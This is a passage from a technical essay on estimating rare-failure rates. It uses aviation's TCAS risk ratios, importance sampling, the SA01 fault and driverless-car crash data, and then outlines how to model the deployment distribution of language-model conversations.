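This is five times the ratio for pilots who always follow TCAS, and about half of it comes from the 4% of encounters in which neither pilot follows it. This mixture leaves out pilots who respond late or move the wrong way. In simulations with the European and ICAO encounter models, Zeitlin and colleagues found that the induced risk rate was about 100 times as high when both pilots responded slowly as when both responded promptly.

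The calculation also leaves out aircraft without transponders, because it covers only correlated encounters. The encounter model contains only pairs of aircraft, so it cannot show whether an instruction to climb away from one aircraft creates a conflict with a third.

The encounter frequency is an average over airspace with very different encounter rates. About half of the recorded flight hours were in class A airspace, where airliners cruise at high altitude, but only 1% of the encounters happened there. This is roughly one encounter every 3,000 flight hours in class A and one every 31 hours elsewhere. Few flights have a risk close to the average, and Espindle and colleagues expected jet airliners to have a much lower NMAC rate than other traffic under air traffic control.

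The choice of encounter model can also change the risk ratio several-fold. Espindle and colleagues and Zeitlin and colleagues give these results for version 7.0:

| Encounter model | Both pilots follow TCAS | One pilot ignores TCAS | Other aircraft has no TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, United States | 1.61% | 9.85% | 12.45% |
| MITRE, United States | 2.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| European | 2.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
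| ICAO | 1.0% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

The differences between models are much larger than the effect of the upgrade in the Lincoln study. In the MITRE model, correcting the reversal fault made TCAS slightly worse in encounters with aircraft that lacked TCAS, raising the ratio from 9.3% to 9.8%.

Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the Lincoln and European results to TCAS having more trouble tracking aircraft that are climbing or descending. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the US model fly level during an encounter, compared with 35% to 55% in the European model. This can explain only a small part of the difference, because in the US model the risk ratio against an aircraft without TCAS was 10.8% if that aircraft flew level and 16.1% if it did not. Even if every such aircraft were climbing or descending, the ratio would be well below the European 23.1%.

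### How the study used importance sampling

Of 500,000 encounters sampled at their natural frequency, about 1,500 would have been near mid-air collisions without TCAS, and about 24 would have been if both pilots had followed TCAS. An estimate based on 24 events has a relative standard error of about 20%.

Espindle and colleagues therefore used importance sampling. They first drew a million encounters at their natural frequency, with TCAS on one aircraft only, and looked at which ones ended in an NMAC. Nearly all of these already had small horizontal and vertical miss distances in the sampled flight paths. The researchers then made small miss distances much more common:

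- They drew 95% of horizontal miss distances from between 0 and 500 feet, and the other 5% from between 500 feet and 3 nautical miles.
- They drew 47.5% of vertical miss distances from between 0 and 100 feet, 17.5% from between 100 and 200 feet, and 15.6% from between 200 and 300 feet. Only 0.1% came from between 900 and 6,000 feet.

About 45% of the sampled encounters (0.95 × 0.475) would therefore have become NMACs if TCAS had done nothing, compared with 0.26% of the recorded encounters. After weighting to correct for this, each sampled encounter that would have become an NMAC counted, on average, as roughly 1/170 of an encounter.

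Both methods gave an NMAC probability of 0.0030 without TCAS, but importance sampling converged to that value with a fraction of the samples. It also tested TCAS on far more difficult encounters, which made it easier to find faults.

The sampling ranges covered every miss distance in the encounter model, as the method requires, but yielded few wide misses. Only about 25 of the 500,000 encounters would have had a horizontal miss distance above 500 feet and a vertical one above 900 feet. If TCAS sometimes turns such an encounter into an NMAC, the estimated frequency of these NMACs depends on a handful of heavily weighted samples. The initial million encounters lessen this concern somewhat, because they included wide misses at their natural frequency.

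Espindle and colleagues chose their sampling ranges by hand after one trial run. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which automates this choice. A program samples encounters, shifts the sampling distribution towards those that led to NMACs, and repeats this several times.

### Why stress tests do not give a rate

A companion study, Chludzinski's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009), examined about 8.4 million simulated encounters without weighting them. The manoeuvres were timed to be as hard as possible for TCAS, much like red teaming in AI. When one pilot ignored TCAS, version 7.1 prevented 648 NMACs that happened under version 7.0 and caused 40 new ones. When both pilots followed TCAS, version 7.1 prevented none and caused 23 new ones.

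The kinds of encounters in the stress test may explain why the last result seems to contradict the small improvement that Espindle and colleagues found when both pilots followed TCAS. In 21 of the 23 new NMACs, both aircraft reported their altitude in steps of 100 feet, which Chludzinski expected to be rare among aircraft with version 7.1. Most of the 23 also involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute. The stress test revealed a real weakness, but nobody could turn the 23 failures into a rate without knowing how often such encounters happen.

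### Risk-ratio limits in standards

According to Katz and colleagues, regulators and standards bodies internationally accept the risk ratio as a safety measure. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) includes a limit on the risk ratio in its requirements for the logic that collision-avoidance systems use to choose their instructions. This ratio measures only the logic, so it leaves out failures to detect the other aircraft and collisions that pilots avoid because an alert made them look outside.

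ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) explains that ICAO based the required performance on what existing equipment, TCAS version 7.1, achieved. It proposes admitting ACAS X, a newer system that picks its instructions from a precomputed table, whereas TCAS uses hand-written rules. In the same kind of safety simulation that engineers had used for version 7.1, the ACAS X version for large airliners had about 20% fewer NMACs than TCAS, and ACAS X did better in every category of the requirements. *Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV* (2022) records that ICAO's council approved the change in March 2022.

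Designers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, repeatedly simulating its performance and adjusting its logic. If designers tune a system and calculate its risk ratio with the same encounter model, the ratio may be lower than it would be in real traffic. Katz and colleagues report that other organisations often evaluate a new system independently before the standards committees approve it. These evaluations help most when they use encounters that weren't used for tuning.

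Drones have no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, so they need a detect-and-avoid system. ASTM International, a standards body, sets performance limits for these systems but doesn't prescribe a sensor or design. Its *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) applies to smaller drones that meet crewed aircraft in low- and medium-risk airspace. A separate ASTM guide describes how to show compliance. Developers use flight tests to check their simulation models, then use the models to calculate risk ratios. One of these ratios compares how often aircraft lose "well clear", a safety margin wider than the near-collision distance, with and without the system.

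A risk ratio for one drone may not hold for another. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024), which reports flight tests of three sensors, concluded that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment. The limits may also change. ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* lists "Refining the Risk Ratios" as its first task, and ASTM will consider new research on them, including ASSURE's *Risk Ratio Validation* (2024).

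The number of NMACs depends on the traffic as well as the risk ratio, so limiting the ratio alone does not limit the number. To find the ratio that a safety target requires, a regulator can divide the target by the NMAC rate without the system. For a target of one NMAC per million flight hours, the ratio must be no higher than about 2% using the US figure of 49 per million without TCAS, or about 16% using the European figure of 6.4 per million.

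## Checking aviation's estimates against what happened in flight

A simulated near-collision rate depends on how aircraft meet and on what pilots do when TCAS gives an instruction. By the early 2000s, TCAS had been in service long enough for engineers to check their assumptions about both against radar and flight-recorder data and against accidents.

### How much the encounter models disagree

When one of two pilots ignores TCAS version 7.0, Zeitlin and colleagues report a risk ratio of 9.7% with the MITRE encounter model, 23.1% with the European model and 42.2% with the ICAO model. (The MITRE figure falls to 9.0% if aircraft report altitude in steps of 25 feet instead of 100.)

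Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between the airspaces. Espindle and colleagues note that the European data came from southern England and France and included a larger share of traffic near airports than the US data. Aircraft near airports climb and descend more, which helps explain why fewer aircraft fly level in the European model. To check the US model, the researchers looked at 10,702 tracks from encounters in which TCAS had given a real instruction. Below 18,000 feet, 60–70% of the aircraft were flying level, close to the model's 60–75%. But the radars that recorded these tracks were near busy airports, while the model covers the whole country.

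ICAO standardised its model only for testing the logic of collision-avoidance systems, according to *Final Report on Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe* (Arino, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002). The model doesn't describe any particular airspace. Different teams should therefore get the same answer from it, but Lincoln Laboratory got the 42.2% and a European team in the same study got 11.0%. Zeitlin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

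ICAO's limit for this case is 32%. Carpenter (2004) writes in *ACAS safety studies* that ICAO based its limits on the performance of TCAS version 7, plus a small margin. One team's result is well above that limit and the other's well below it, so the teams probably set up their simulations differently.

In every model, repairing a fault in version 7.0's reversal logic lowered the risk ratio when one pilot ignores TCAS. The ratio fell from 9.7% to 8.1% in the MITRE model and from 23.1% to 20.2% in the European one. In the ICAO model, it fell from 42.2% to 32.0% in Lincoln's runs and from 11.0% to 7.0% in the European team's. Engineers therefore had better reason to trust the comparison between versions than any single ratio.

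### Why the baseline rates differ by a factor of 160

Zeitlin and colleagues assumed 0.3 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per million flight hours without TCAS, while the 2008 US model implies 49. The lower figure was not measured. Carpenter explains that a European project "forced" the collision rate without TCAS to be 3 per 100 million flight hours, without claiming that this was correct, because the risk ratio was sensitive to the rate and nobody had clear evidence of its true value. At ten NMACs per collision, that rate gives the 0.3 NMACs per million flight hours that Zeitlin and colleagues used, citing an earlier paper by Carpenter. Neither Zeitlin and colleagues nor Espindle and colleagues explain why the US figure is so much higher.

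The US figure is also a poor guide to collisions. The radar data behind it contained about 1,000 NMACs in nine months. If one in ten had been a collision, the United States would have had about 100 mid-air collisions in that time, far more than occurred. The one-in-ten rule assumes that only luck keeps such aircraft apart. But Espindle and colleagues note that US rules let pilots under air traffic control take over responsibility for keeping clear of an aircraft they can see, while European rules do not. This may bring aircraft closer without making them unsafe, so some of the recorded NMACs were probably passes between pilots who could see each other.

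Carpenter warns against multiplying a risk ratio from one model by a baseline from another source. Suppose a model gives an induced risk ratio of 4%, and an engineer assumes one collision per million flight hours without TCAS. Multiplying them gives 4 induced collisions per 100 million hours, but this is wrong unless the model has the same baseline. Lowering the baseline does not make induced collisions rarer, so the induced ratio rose when analysts lowered the baseline in their models.

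### How pilots respond

Arino and colleagues compared the standard pilot response used in TCAS simulations with flight-recorder data on 61 real TCAS instructions. In 56 cases the pilot had to change the aircraft's vertical speed, and pilots reacted in only 31 of them. None of these reactions was close to the standard one. Some pilots climbed or descended faster than TCAS had asked, while others started late and moved too gently. The researchers then simulated European traffic with each kind of pilot:

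| How all pilots with TCAS respond | Risk ratio | Induced part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard response | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| Faster than instructed | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Late and too gentle | 63.3% | 33.7% |

With slow responses, the risk ratio is seven times as high as with standard ones, and TCAS induces more than half of the remaining NMACs.

In Arino and colleagues' simulations of two aircraft with TCAS and ideal pilots, the risk ratio was 3.3%. It was 29.9% for the whole European airspace, when they also allowed for pilots who do not respond and for aircraft without TCAS, which were about 37% of the total.

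Later monitoring also found that many pilots responded poorly. Zeitlin and colleagues report that in radar data from the Boston area, most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, and a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction. Eurocontrol's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) covers 1,268 TCAS instructions in British and French radar data from 2009. When told to climb or descend, pilots did so correctly 55% of the time below about 13,500 feet and 65% of the time above it. They did nothing, or the opposite, in 26% of cases at the lower altitudes and 14% at the higher ones. Some of these pilots may have seen the other aircraft, so ignoring the instruction was not necessarily dangerous.

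### SA01: a fault in the reversal logic

When two aircraft with TCAS meet, their units coordinate so that one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend. If one pilot goes the wrong way, TCAS may need to reverse both instructions. Version 7.0 could do this, but its design limited it in two ways. When the software checked whether an instruction would still work, it assumed that its own pilot would obey. It also could not reverse an instruction while the aircraft were at almost the same altitude. If one pilot was told to climb but descended, and the other descended as instructed, both aircraft could keep descending together without a reversal. Engineers labelled this fault SA01.

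Eurocontrol says its analysts predicted the fault from simulations in early 2000. On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided in Japanese airspace, and people were injured. Investigators of the fault believe it contributed to the near-collision.

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. As they began to descend, TCAS told them to climb and told the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. TCAS then told the 757's crew to descend faster, and they did. The controller had received no acknowledgement from the Tupolev's crew and repeated the instruction, so they also descended faster, even though TCAS was now telling them to climb more steeply. The aircraft collided at 34,890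 feet, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS never reversed its instructions because the aircraft stayed at almost the same altitude as each other as they descended. Eurocontrol concludes that a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid the collision.

By 2006, Zeitlin and colleagues knew of 12 SA01 incidents: eight in Europe, one in Japan and three in the United States. Monitoring programmes found most of them, and every programme that looked for such events found some.

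### From two events to a collision rate

The first estimate of how often SA01 occurred came from one major European airline, which had two events in about 423,000 flight hours between April 2001 and May 2002. That is 4.7 events per million flight hours. With only two events, the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 17 per million.

The next step was to estimate how likely an event was to end in a collision. As Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling*, describe the method, Eurocontrol took the average miss distances in eight known events, 4,860 feet horizontally and 223 feet vertically. It then assumed that an event was equally likely to end anywhere in a rectangle of that size. Dividing the area within the NMAC limits by the area of the rectangle, and counting one NMAC in ten as a collision, gives:

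> probability of collision per event = (500 × 100) / (4,860 × 223) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0046

Multiplying this by 4.7 events per million gives 2.2 collisions per 100 million flight hours. Europe had about 12.5 million flight hours a year, so the expected rate was roughly one collision every four years. The 95% interval for the event rate gives a range from one collision a year to one every 30 years. Even the lowest rate is more than twice the tolerable limit for catastrophic equipment failures, which Eurocontrol gives as one per billion flight hours.

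Kuchar and colleagues argue that the estimated probability of collision was at least eight times too high. They point out that if miss distances are spread evenly over a rectangle, their average lies at its centre, so the rectangle should have been twice as wide and twice as high. This change cuts the probability to a quarter.

They also doubt that the distances are spread evenly. In 133 close encounters in which TCAS had given an instruction, only 3.8% of the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally. An even spread would have put 10.3% within that distance, so the researchers cut the probability by a further factor of about two.

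The first correction follows from Eurocontrol's assumption and is hard to dispute. The second is weaker because the 133 encounters were not SA01 events. Kuchar and colleagues had no good data on vertical distances either, and they acknowledge that the factor of eight would shrink if SA01 tends to bring aircraft closer vertically. With the full correction, the estimate becomes one collision every 30 years, which is still nearly three times the tolerable rate.

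### What more data changed

In 2010 Eurocontrol revised the estimate with data from another 3.4 million flight hours, in which it found two more SA01 events. The new rate was 1.2 events per million flight hours, about a quarter of the first estimate but within that estimate's 95% interval. The new rate may still be slightly high, because the monitoring programmes recorded 12 events in 11.6 million hours, or 1.0 per million. The published rate corresponds to 14 events, so it seems to include the two accidents, which happened outside the monitored hours.

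Eurocontrol suggests that the rate fell because analysts were searching less aggressively and pilots had become more aware of the problem. Chance may also explain some of the drop, since the first estimate was based on only two events.

The revision also covered a second problem, in which pilots misunderstood the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster. Eurocontrol had estimated that the two problems together would cause one collision every 3 years in Europe. It now estimated one every 7.5 years, with a 95% interval of 5 to 11 years. That interval does not account for the dispute over the probability of collision. Eurocontrol mentions that another method gives a risk a quarter as high, which would mean one collision every 30 years, far outside the interval.

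The FAA raised this dispute when Europe proposed to make version 7.1 compulsory. Its comments appear in the *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2010-03* (2010), published by EASA, the European aviation safety regulator. US monitoring had found SA01 events at about the European rate, but the FAA expected one collision every 21 years rather than every 3. It added that almost eight years had passed since the Überlingen collision without another. EASA replied that the risk was real and that only luck seemed to have prevented collisions in a significant number of serious incidents.

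Eight years without a collision are weak evidence. If collisions happen at random, the chance of eight years without one is 7% at the European rate of one every 3 years on average, and 68% at the FAA's rate of one every 21 years. But the FAA started counting just after an accident, which favours the lower rate. Counting from January 2000, when Europe began requiring TCAS on large aircraft, there was one collision in about ten years. The chance of exactly one collision in that time is about 12% at the European rate and 30% at the FAA's. EASA went ahead with its proposal, with a compliance date of December 2015.

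### What simulation could not supply

Simulation revealed the SA01 fault before either accident and let engineers test the repair. In encounters designed to produce SA01 events, Zeitlin and colleagues found that the repair cut the probability of an NMAC by 46%. The reduction was only about 24% at the lowest altitudes, where TCAS gives its first instruction 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach and has little time to detect that a pilot isn't following it.

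Simulation could not show how often SA01 would happen in service, so engineers needed records of real flights. In the Lincoln model, a pilot who ignores TCAS moves against its instruction only by chance, because each aircraft's vertical motion changes independently of the other's. But at Überlingen, the controller and TCAS responded to the same conflict by giving the Tupolev's crew opposite instructions within moments of each other.

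The case for the upgrade also depended on how often real pilots obey TCAS. In Lincoln's simulations with the European model, the repaired logic prevented more NMACs than it caused unless pilots obeyed TCAS more than about 99% of the time. Radar monitoring was needed to find the actual rate, which was well below that.

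## Applying the method to driverless cars

Driverless cars were the first AI systems to raise aviation's problem on a large scale. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety through test driving alone. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* bound, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

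Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe, in terms of either deaths or injuries. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher than human drivers'. But Kalra and Paddock treat such figures as a theoretical lower bound, because a real fleet would injure some people over that distance.

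*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several estimates of this kind for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism does not apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, because it comes from the exact binomial formula.

### From recorded driving to a distribution of cut-ins

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, built the equivalent of an encounter model for one situation, the cut-in, where one car changes lanes in front of another. Their data came from ordinary driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, by 98 cars with cameras that measured the distance to other vehicles. They found 403,581 lane changes and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap between the cars was closing, one for every 7.64 miles driven.

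Three variables describe each cut-in: the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The researchers sampled speeds from the recorded values and fitted curves to the other two variables. Engineers can treat other situations the same way. The variables for car-following are the two speeds and the gap, while those for a crossing are both vehicles' speeds and their distances from the point where their paths meet.

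A fitted curve can generate cut-ins more dangerous than any in the data, but how often it does so depends on the type of curve. Zhao and colleagues found that two types fitted time to collision almost equally well, and they chose the simpler one. Two curves that give similar probabilities for ordinary cut-ins can give very different probabilities for the extreme ones that cause crashes, so the estimated crash rate may depend heavily on this choice.

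### Speeding up the test

Zhao and colleagues then used importance sampling to make dangerous cut-ins more common. They chose the sampling distribution with the cross-entropy method, simulating 500 cut-ins in each round of the search for crashes. This mainly shortened the time to collision, which triggers the simulated car's emergency braking. They then weighted the results and converted them into miles of driving, using the natural frequency of one cut-in every 7.64 miles.

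The table compares the miles needed for equally precise estimates. A conflict means the tested car comes too close to the car ahead, within about 30 feet.

| Event | Miles at natural frequency | Miles in the accelerated test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of this. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the uneventful miles between cut-ins.

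To check for bias, the researchers also ran the simulation at natural frequencies, and both methods converged to the same conflict and crash rates. They stopped once the estimates were within 20% at 80% confidence, which implies about 41 crashes in 47.1 million miles, or one every 1.15 million miles. This check can reveal a mistake in the weights, but not in the cut-in model or the simulated car, because both simulations used the same ones. The car's braking only approximated that of a 2011 Volvo.

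### Traffic that reacts

Replaying recorded traffic works badly because the other drivers in a recording can't react. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind it keeps going and may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Zhao and colleagues' model has a similar limitation, since the car that cuts in keeps a constant speed. The problem is smaller in aviation, where an encounter lasts under a minute and usually involves two aircraft, whereas a car may interact with hundreds of others in an hour.

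Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore simulated continuous traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. Every second, each simulated driver either changes lane or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. The probability of each choice comes from what recorded drivers did at similar speeds and distances from other cars, so a driver behind the tested car is likely to slow down when the tested car brakes. In 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, the speeds and the gaps between cars closely matched the recorded ones. The recordings covered only motorway driving on dry roads in daylight, so a crash rate from this model would not apply to rain or darkness.

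Importance sampling becomes difficult in such traffic because a test's weight is the product of the weights of all the choices in it. Suppose a driver in a certain position cuts in once in 1,000 seconds, and the tester raises this to once in 10 seconds. Each cut-in then has a weight of 0.01, and each second the driver stays in lane has a weight of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. Two cut-ins in one test bring its weight down to about 0.0001. If the tester altered hundreds of choices, the weights would vary so much that a few tests would largely determine the result.

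Feng and colleagues avoid this by altering only the choices of the most threatening vehicle at critical moments. All other choices keep their natural probabilities and so have a weight of 1. This works if a few vehicles cause most crashes within a short time. As evidence, they cite US data for 2018, in which 91.5% of fatal injuries occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway, this cut the number of tests needed from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of about 2,100. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate matched the rate in natural traffic, 1.58 in 10 million.

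This check is fairly loose. The researchers ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, which at that rate means only about 37 crashes, so the natural rate is uncertain by about a third in either direction. The rates for separate types of crash are even less certain. The check also compares one simulation with another. Feng and colleagues argue that results in their natural traffic can represent real-world safety because the traffic comes entirely from recorded driving, but traffic that matches how people usually drive may still have the wrong frequency of rare, dangerous manoeuvres.

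They also tried a more standard training method, in which the network learned from the traffic it generated. The tested car crashed more and more often during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. They could have missed this error if they hadn't compared the results with natural traffic.

### Crash rates on the road

The largest body of evidence on driverless crash rates comes from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

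| Crash severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation based on the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply (about 3, 80 and 183). The calculation assumes the human benchmark is exact, so the intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the benchmark.

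Building the human benchmark also requires a model of the deployment distribution. Human injury rates in Waymo's data range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and vary within each city. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

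*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers. In those years driverless operators had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60–75%). For non-fatal injury crashes, the reduction was 81% (68–89%).

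Teoh and colleagues' human injury crash rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles would be within about 2% of Waymo's human benchmarks if they also included the correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark would still be about 3.6 times as high as theirs. Geography probably explains much of this difference, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the places where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark and 76% below Teoh and colleagues' rate.

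Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody in them, so fewer people were at risk. That doesn't affect the airbag figures, which show a similar reduction. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. To address the age of the cars, Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than people driving recent models.

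It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, even though Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would have about six over 271 million miles, and Waymo's total would be significantly lower only if it were zero or one.

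These results apply only to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that studies of crash rates can cover only operators that publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless service in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage.

### Whether simulation predicted the road results

No operator seems to have published a simulation-based forecast of its crash rate before release and then compared it with results on the road. Waymo decides whether software is ready through a separate internal process and describes its road data as "retrospective validation".

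The closest thing to a forecast is a study in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo (2023) cited these reconstructions alongside results from its first million driverless miles, in which it had two collisions serious enough to report to the police. But because every reconstruction starts from a crash that a human driver had, the study covers only crashes that the software would prevent or fail to prevent ("resolved" and "unresolved" in aviation's terms). It leaves out new crashes that the software would cause ("induced"), so it can't give a total crash rate.

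Forecasting the rate of each type of crash would be a harder test of the method than forecasting the overall rate. In Waymo's data, injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes are only 48% below it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. To predict the 40% figure, a simulation would need a good model of how people drive behind a Waymo car, which may differ from how they drive behind each other.

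### What carried over from aviation

Researchers could reuse most of aviation's procedure, from turning recorded traffic into a distribution to weighting the results of dangerous cases. As in aviation, they had to make sure that the rates they compared used the same units. Waymo notes that for every million miles driven in the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national crash rate would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

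The risk ratio was harder to apply to driverless cars. Engineers can run the same encounter with and without TCAS, but a driverless car replaces the driver, so the comparison run needs a simulated human. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. That sets a higher standard than the average driver, but Waymo can't easily turn it into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and watching the road. The field also lacked a counterpart to ICAO's limits on the risk ratio. In 2021, Feng and colleagues found no consensus or standard procedure for testing driverless cars.

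Injury crashes are also common enough that, once a large fleet is running, their rate can be measured without simulation. At the human benchmark rate, a car has one about every 265,000 miles. But Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases, and the average injury rate over past releases may not hold for the next one. Until a new release has driven enough miles, developers have to estimate its crash rate by simulation or assume that it is at least as safe as its predecessors.

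## Building a deployment-distribution model for a language model

A few numbers, such as positions and speeds, are enough to describe an encounter between two aircraft or two cars, but a conversation with a language model has no equally obvious description. Someone building a deployment-distribution model therefore has to decide what one encounter is and which of its features to record before counting anything.

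### What counts as an encounter

An encounter can be a turn, a whole conversation, an agent task or a single tool call, such as running a command. The choice should depend on the failure. A turn is enough for an invented fact, because a single response contains the whole failure. The grader that Williams and colleagues use labels only the last response in each conversation. A conversation is a better unit for failures that build up slowly, such as reinforcing a user's delusion. For an agent that might delete a customer's files, the natural encounter is a tool call where the agent has permission to delete, because the failure can't happen anywhere else. This choice removes most of the uneventful traffic, as aviation's filter does by selecting aircraft on course to come close.

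The unit also affects how common each kind of use appears to be. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, published with its statistics on ChatGPT use, notes that some shares changed when researchers sampled all messages equally instead of taking one message from each sampled conversation. Suppose 90% of conversations contain 2 user messages and 10% contain 30. The long conversations then account for 62.5% of all messages. If the model fails on one message in 1,000 in long conversations and never in short ones, the true rate is 62.5 failures per 100,000 messages, but taking one message from each conversation would give an estimate of 10 per 100,000.

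Usage is harder to count for agents than for chat. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into smaller requests, which the company's classifier labels as distinct tasks (Anthropic, March 2026). The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt (Anthropic, June 2026). If people moved this work from chat to Claude Code, the number of user prompts would fall by a factor of about 13 even if they wrote just as many posts. An analyst who records turns and tool calls per task can convert between units later.

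### Variables and their dependencies

The variables worth recording are those that affect how likely the model is to fail or how much harm a failure would do. A reasonable first list is:

- the user's aim, the subject and the language
- the length of the conversation, and how persistently the user repeats a request that the model has refused
- the kind of system prompt, which is the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model
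- the tools the model can use and the permissions that come with them

The distribution of conversations also varies with the date. Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May.

Treating related variables as independent can give badly wrong frequencies. Suppose users ask the model to delete something in 1% of turns, and the model has permission to delete in 1% of turns. If the two were independent, they would occur together in one turn in 10,000. If users ask for deletions only when the model has permission, the two occur together in one turn in 100.

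The product that people use also affects how they use the model for a given task. Anthropic rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat. About two-thirds of the overall difference arose because people left more to Claude's judgement on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks. A model of the distribution that included the task but not the product would miss most of this difference.

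### Counting the parameters

Even with few categories for each variable, the eight variables have 64 million possible combinations. A full table would need a probability for each combination, while a Bayesian network, as in the Lincoln encounter models, needs far fewer. Here is one possible network, with invented categories and dependencies:

| Variable | Categories | Depends directly on | Parameters |
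|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | nothing | 9 |
| Tools | 8 | system prompt | 70 |
| Permissions | 4 | system prompt, tools | 240 |
| Subject | 50 | system prompt | 490 |
| Language | 20 | system prompt | 190 |
| User's aim | 10 | subject | 450 |
| Length | 5 | aim, tools | 320 |
| Persistence | 4 | aim, length | 150 |
| All | 64,000,000 combinations | | 1,919 |

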